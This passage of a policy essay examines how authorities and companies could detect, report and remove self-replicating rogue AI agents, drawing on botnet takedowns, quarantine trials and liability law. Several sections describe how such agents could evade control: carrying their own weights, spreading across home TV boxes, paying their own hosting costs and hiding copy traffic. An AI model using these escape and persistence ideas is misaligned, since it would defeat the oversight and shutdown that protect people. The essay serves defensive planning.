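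His practical advice still fills a gap. He recommends that companies keep their logs for longer, inventory the agents they use and revoke an agent's access tokens as well as stopping the program. The federal practices ask a developer to revoke only the credentials it controls, so the victim has to deal with the rest. Mitiga stands to gain if companies take the advice, because it sells help with incidents like these, but that doesn't make the advice wrong.

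The definition leaves a more important gap for weak rogue agents. An agent that a criminal releases to spread is following instructions, so its spread isn't a control incident, even after the criminal can no longer recall it. An abandoned agent may also be following its owner's old instructions. Only an escape clearly fits the definition, and only while there is an operator whose limits the agent can break. A copy of Qwen that nobody controls could therefore spread for months without meeting the agencies' definition.

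*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control more broadly, as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This could include an agent without an operator, but it might exclude a weak one because the consequences must be potentially catastrophic.

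#### What NIST plans next

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST intends to revise its main handbook on incident response. One part would deal with cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible second part with misuse, malfunction and other unintended harm. NIST also plans a standing group in which organisations can compare what they have learned. Advice on handling an agent with no owner would fit naturally in the second part, though the published plans don't mention such a case.

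The plans come from a workshop with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants noted that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that has access to several services, a problem that would be acute with a spreading agent. They suggested limiting and revoking the agent's credentials instead. This could work against a text-file agent, but it would not stop one that carries its own weights. An earlier report by NIST (2026), from March, found repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems and incidents after deployment.

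### Who would report an agent without an operator

SAFE, Manifold's ledger, the AI laws and the federal guidance all depend largely on the operator's account of an incident. The operator can write a better report than anyone else because it knows which model it ran, what it told the agent to do and what the agent did. It is also the party most embarrassed by the incident, which helps explain the delays. A rogue agent has no operator to report on it, and anyone who released it on purpose has good reason to stay silent.

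The owner of a hijacked server, a hosting company with a suspicious customer, or a model supplier that sees similar requests from many addresses may also notice part of an incident. Outsiders such as Dream and Unit 42, which had no duty to look, revealed some of this year's clearest cases.

An outsider who does find a problem may not know where to report it. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* explains that even experienced researchers struggle to find the right channel for reporting a flaw in an AI system. Each developer has its own inboxes and rules, and a report to one doesn't reach the others, so the finder has to notify everyone concerned. The initiative has built a common reporting tool to address this. Rogue agents are harder to report because the finder may not know whose model the agent uses, and the developer of an open-weight model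 could do little with the report anyway.

SAFE could help if its members adopted a broad version of the draft. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review, the proposed membership includes hosting companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and independent researchers, who are the most likely to see an agent that isn't theirs. The draft also covers open and closed systems equally, and SAFE might publish rules that other companies could use to detect similar agents. But the draft's main duties seem to be written for a member's own AI systems. The working group would need to state that a member should also report an agent that isn't its own, even if the member can't identify the model or prove that nobody controls the agent.

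The victim of an agent that carries its own weights would know more about the model than an operator usually tells the public. The agent leaves its weights on the victim's disk, so investigators can compare the file with published models and identify the exact version. The disk may also hold the agent's instructions. In Palisade's longest chain, every copy passed on the original prompt, so two victims who found the same unusual prompt could conclude that the same population had reached them both. Matching weights alone would not show this, since thousands of unrelated people run identical copies of Qwen. Investigators would have to save the files before anyone wiped the machine. They should also save any outside web pages the agent had used, because such pages can change or disappear, as the founders of the AI insurance and standards company AIUC warn in an SC Media column.

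Shared records would also allow a rough estimate of how many copies nobody has found. Biologists count fish in a lake by marking a first catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hosting companies find 40 copies of an agent and volunteers independently find 30, of which six are on both lists. The volunteers have found six of the hosting companies' 40, or 15%. If they found the same share of all copies, the total is

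30 / 0.15 = 200

and 136 copies are still unknown, since the two lists contain 64 different ones between them. The estimate would be too low if both groups tended to find the same conspicuous copies, and it would also go wrong if copies appeared and disappeared between the two searches. But it is impossible to make at all if the hosting companies and the volunteers keep separate lists and describe what they found in different ways.

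## Who could find and shut down a spreading agent

A hosting company that finds a copy of a rogue agent on its own machines can delete it, but it can't delete copies on somebody else's machines in another country. Nobody has yet had to remove a whole population of AI agents, so the best evidence comes from botnets. Defenders have had some success cutting botnets off from their operators, but much less cleaning the infected machines. A rogue agent has no operator to cut off, so defenders would mostly have to remove it from the machines it runs on.

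### From the first report to the last copy

Suppose somebody released an agent built on a small open-weight model, told it to survive and spread, and then lost control of it. An engineering firm in Germany finds a copy on one of its GPU servers after the server slows down. The copy has been exchanging files with a rented server in another country and with TV boxes in several hundred homes.

The firm can disconnect and wipe its own server, preferably after saving the disk's contents as evidence. The EU's NIS2 directive may also require it to warn the authorities. The firm has no power over the rented server, so it writes to the hosting company.

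The hosting company can probably act fastest, because its contracts normally let it suspend a customer whose server attacks others. In the EU, the Digital Services Act doesn't require hosting companies to monitor everything their customers store, but a company that learns of illegal material and leaves it in place can lose its protection from liability. A careful company would want more than an email from a stranger before cutting off a paying customer. The case stalls with the hosting company if it ignores the email or is in a country with weaker rules.

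The firm knows the internet addresses of the television boxes but not who owns them. Only the households' internet providers can match the addresses to customers. A provider may warn its customers or restrict their connections, but much of the guidance on doing so is voluntary, and each provider can act only on its own network.

The maker of the boxes could fix the weakness in all of them with one update. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require manufacturers to provide security updates from December 2027, but that will do little to protect unbranded boxes that people already own. Centrum.cz (2026) advises owners to disconnect and replace cheap boxes that receive no updates.

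A national cyber agency can collect reports, warn providers and contact its counterparts abroad. It can mostly just advise households. The Czech agency, NÚKIB, for example, tells them to change default passwords and stop using devices that no longer receive updates.

Police can seize a server if a court allows it. In April 2021 an American court went further and authorised the FBI to delete malicious programs from hundreds of hacked email servers in the United States without asking the owners first. A court might authorise similar action against copies of an agent. For a server abroad, however, the police would need a foreign authority's help. A formal request can take months, whereas the agent in the Palisade tests reached three more countries in under three hours.

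A population of agents dies out once the average copy leaves fewer than one successor, so the authorities wouldn't have to find the last copy, which nobody would be able to recognize. If most copies depended on the networks of a few large hosting companies and internet providers, quick action by those companies could be enough.

### Conficker: cut off but not cleaned up

Conficker, a computer worm, appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed a few weeks earlier. Every day, the worm used a formula to generate 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions. Its author could send new instructions by registering just one of them. Defenders worked out the formula and tried to register or block all the addresses first.

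The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes the informal group that fought the Conficker worm. Its members included Microsoft, antivirus firms, university researchers, the companies that run .com and other address endings, and ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses worldwide. Many members already knew each other, and many worked unpaid on nights and weekends. The group needed China's help to block addresses ending in .cn, and got it more easily than expected.

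The author then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day under more than 100 national domain endings. The group had less than three weeks to get the national registries to help. Most agreed, but some said they needed a court order before they could block an address that somebody already owned, and a few said that complying would break their country's rules. Police forces from several countries followed the discussion but were unable or unwilling to contribute formally.

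The group largely kept the author from using the Conficker botnet, although two missed addresses in March 2009 let some machines update themselves. Its members thought their biggest failure was not getting the infected machines cleaned. *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (Chapman, 2011) reported that Conficker was still on more than five million computers when the study came out in January 2011.

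Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, tracked Conficker infections in 62 countries until September 2014, when nearly a million machines worldwide were still infected. Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres that worked with internet providers to help people clean their computers. Conficker declined no faster there than in countries without such centres. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year. At that rate, five million infected machines in January 2011 would fall to about 900,000 by September 2014, close to the actual number.

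The study compared countries rather than running an experiment, and it may understate what such centres can do. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers saw little point in cleaning up a botnet that its author could no longer use. Providers would have a better reason to act against a rogue agent, because each copy carries its own instructions and keeps working, while the machines still infected with Conficker received no orders. Blocking the author's messages, which was the group's main success, would do nothing to stop an agent.

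### Mirai and the value of quarantine

The evidence about removing malware is better for Mirai, which infects cameras, routers and other household devices, because researchers ran a randomised trial. For *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues worked with a European internet provider with several million customers, and randomly divided 123 customers with infected devices into three groups. The provider quarantined the first group, blocking almost all their internet access and showing them a page of cleaning instructions. It sent the second group only an email, and told the third nothing for 14 days. The researchers also tracked three groups outside the trial.

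| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial: quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Trial: email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Trial: no notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Earlier quarantine, with a more technical message | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Provider's cheaper brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

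Quarantine raised the share of customers who were clean after two weeks by 18 percentage points, from 74% among those who received no notice to 92%. About 3 of the 40 quarantined customers were still infected, compared with 11 of the 43 who received no notice. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.036), though the groups are small. Email had no measurable effect.

La Nouvelle Tribune (2026), reporting on Anthropic's television-box experiments, cites the 92% and 74% figures as good news for defenders. These figures are less reassuring for an agent than for Mirai, which disappears when the owner restarts the device. An agent that stored its weights on the device and launched at startup would survive a restart, so fewer infections would clear up on their own.

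A provider also has to know which customers are infected. The one in the trial relied on a daily list from Shadowserver, a security nonprofit, which showed only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers' best sensor detected on a given day. Suppose a provider learned of one infected home in ten and got the same results as in the trial. Quarantine would raise the share of all infected homes that were clean after two weeks from 74% to only about 76%:

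0.1 × 92% + 0.9 × 74% ≈ 76%

Reinfection was rarer than the researchers had feared. Only 5% of the 97 customers in the earlier group were reinfected over five months, although vulnerable devices in the laboratory caught Mirai again within minutes. Çetin and colleagues could not explain the difference. Many customers had misunderstood the problem and, for example, ran antivirus software on a PC to clean a different device.

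More than 87% of the Mirai-infected addresses belonged to household broadband networks, so internet providers are in the best position to reach the owners. But providers pay for quarantine, and much of the benefit goes to other people. Noroozian's *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* describes quarantine as effective but costly and hard to scale, and considers two alternatives. Reducing the number of exposed devices made no significant difference, but providers that were good at cleaning up other malware also had fewer Mirai infections.

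Kimwolf shows how large such a botnet can still become. Cybernews reported in 2025 that it included more than 1.8 million Android devices, and later estimates exceed two million. These counts come from different groups, so they don't prove that it grew, but they don't suggest a quick clean-up either. Much of what is publicly known about Kimwolf comes from outsiders. Researchers at the security firm Synthient documented it in early 2026, according to Centrum.cz, and the journalist Brian Krebs described how millions of such devices pass on other people's internet traffic without their owners' knowledge. A factory reset may not protect a device that shipped with an open maintenance connection, because the reset could open it again. Nobody appears to have run a trial like the Mirai one on Kimwolf, so it is unclear how much quarantine would help.

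### When the malware can adapt

Defenders against Conficker could get ahead of its author because every infected machine used the same formula to choose where to look for instructions. A replicating agent needs no fixed meeting place, and earlier botnets without one have been harder to shut down. Mozi, whose machines passed instructions to one another, still had active members nearly two years after its takedown.

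Some agents would still depend on something defenders could shut down, such as a model supplier or a few machines with GPUs. If a copy is spread over 15 television boxes, an internet provider may stop the whole copy by quarantining one household, at least until the copy finds a replacement box.

An adaptable agent could also find new ways into computers. Conficker's author took more than five weeks to release a version that spread through USB sticks and weak passwords, while an agent could try a different method on each machine. A single patch wouldn't stop it, but patches would still reduce the number of easy targets, though many people are slow to install them. One security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the Conficker patch more than two months after its release. Asghari and colleagues consider automatic updates and automatic cleaning among the strongest tools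 available, because they don't require the owner to do anything.

TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a further difficulty, an agent that could pay its own running costs. A hosting company has little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time, so this agent may be harder to notice than one on a hijacked server. However, its payments leave records that may make it easier to trace once somebody starts looking, and a freelance platform or a cryptocurrency exchange can freeze its account.

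Copying may also reveal an agent. According to TechRadar, a replicator has to choose between spreading fast and staying hidden, because newly infected devices receive transfers of several gigabytes. Such transfers are a useful sign on a company's server but may be a poor one in homes. If an agent compressed Gemma4-26B-A4B to half a byte per parameter, the model would take up about 13 GB. Split across 15 television boxes, it would need less than 1 GB on each, and a film can be larger than that. Constant traffic between boxes in different homes might be a better clue.

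Old malware defenses should work best if they don't depend on how the malware behaves. Quarantine cuts off an infected device whatever program is on it, and wiping a server removes an agent however clever it is, provided the owner also closes off the way it got in.

### Identity checks, registers and emergency plans

According to Reid and colleagues, interactions between agents can lead to failures such as agent populations that replicate or capture shared infrastructure. They explain that on the open internet, the controls depend increasingly on shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action. A company can restrict its own agents but can't stop an outbreak alone.

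#### Checking who rents computing power

Governments could require hosting companies to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers of American cloud companies. These checks would make it harder for an agent to rent hardware by itself. They would probably help most with abandoned agents, because the hosting company would know whom to call.

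An agent could still get around the checks by using a human helper or false details, and the checks would be useless against an agent on hijacked machines. They would also cost small hosting companies proportionally more than large ones, and take anonymity away from customers with good reasons to want it. A rule limited to powerful machines would be cheaper and less intrusive, but a consumer graphics card can already run a compressed version of Qwen3.6-27B, so the cutoff would have to be low. A country that acted alone might only push some customers to hosting companies abroad.

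#### Registering agents

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose an independent register that would link every agent to an identified person or company. Machine-readable legal terms would define what each agent may do, and software would check the agent's actions against those terms as it worked. The responsible person or company could revoke the agent's authority, and organisations would admit only registered agents to their systems.

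A rogue agent wouldn't register, but exclusion could still hurt it if it needed to open accounts, find paid work or rent servers. A register would also make unregistered agents easier to notice. But most large platforms would have to take part, and an agent could steal the credentials of a registered one. The register also wouldn't keep an agent off a television box that lets anyone in. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits. Companies would have to pay to check every agent, including the great majority that are harmless, so registration is easier to justify for its general legal benefits than as a defence against rogue agents alone.

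#### Planning for an emergency

Somani and colleagues, in their report for the research organisation RAND, want governments to prepare for loss-of-control incidents. Their definition covers only potentially catastrophic incidents, so a plan for weak agents would need a lower trigger. It would also have to specify who coordinates the response, which hosting companies and internet providers to call after hours, and how to pass evidence across borders.

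The Conficker group's experience suggests that some of this would cost little. Its members recommended hiring two or three people to track the volunteers' work, storing shared data at a neutral site and creating an official channel for alerting the US government. Researchers had relied mostly on personal contacts. President Obama described the federal response to Conficker as disorganised and said no single agency had enough authority for the task.

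Many members of the Conficker group nevertheless doubted that a permanent organisation was the right answer, because the next threat would require different people. That is a reasonable argument against a large new agency, but not against keeping a contact list and practising with it. Mistaken shutdowns are a more serious concern. The group sometimes took down legitimate websites, though The Rendon Group found that this was rare and that the owners soon got their sites back. Shutting down the wrong GPU server could interrupt a hospital or destroy weeks of research, so a plan would need a quick way to appeal.

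### Who pays when nobody knows the operator

The obvious person to prosecute or sue is whoever released the spreading agent. If investigators can't identify that person, the victims have to find another defendant or bear the loss. Blycha and colleagues use the term "legal attribution gap" for the difficulty of connecting an agent's actions to a responsible person. Existing technical standards can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for what it did there.

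So far, courts have mostly had easier cases, in which a known company ran the system. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. These cases may help with an abandoned agent if hosting records reveal its owner. Blycha and colleagues explain that liability generally depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. An owner therefore couldn't escape liability just by saying that the agent had acted unpredictably.

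If the owner remains unknown, a victim's chances of winning a claim against someone else depend on what that party knew. The case against a hosting company is strongest if it received a clear warning and did nothing. After Kimwolf, the maker of a television box with an open maintenance connection would struggle to argue that an attack was unforeseeable. But victims may be unable to find the maker of an unbranded box and have to sue the importer or shop instead. A household that didn't know its box was infected would be an unlikely defendant.

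Suing the publisher of the weights would be difficult. Alibaba could argue that thousands of people use Qwen safely, that someone else instructed the agent, and that the victim had left a server open. The case would be stronger if Alibaba's own tests had shown that the model could spread. This gives developers a reason not to test for replication, which is one argument for making such tests compulsory.

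Blycha and colleagues consider it an open question whether whoever deploys an agent should be strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault. Strict liability would make it easier for victims to win against a known operator, but it wouldn't help them find an unknown one. Extending it to publishers of open-weight models would give victims someone to sue, but it would also make publication very risky, because even a careful developer would have to pay for harm that strangers caused with its model.

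With a compensation fund, victims would not need to find a defendant. Many countries have one for people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. Hosting companies and large developers could pay into a similar fund for damage by agents. Careful companies would object to paying for careless ones, and the fund would need a reliable way to tell damage by a rogue agent from damage by an ordinary hacker.
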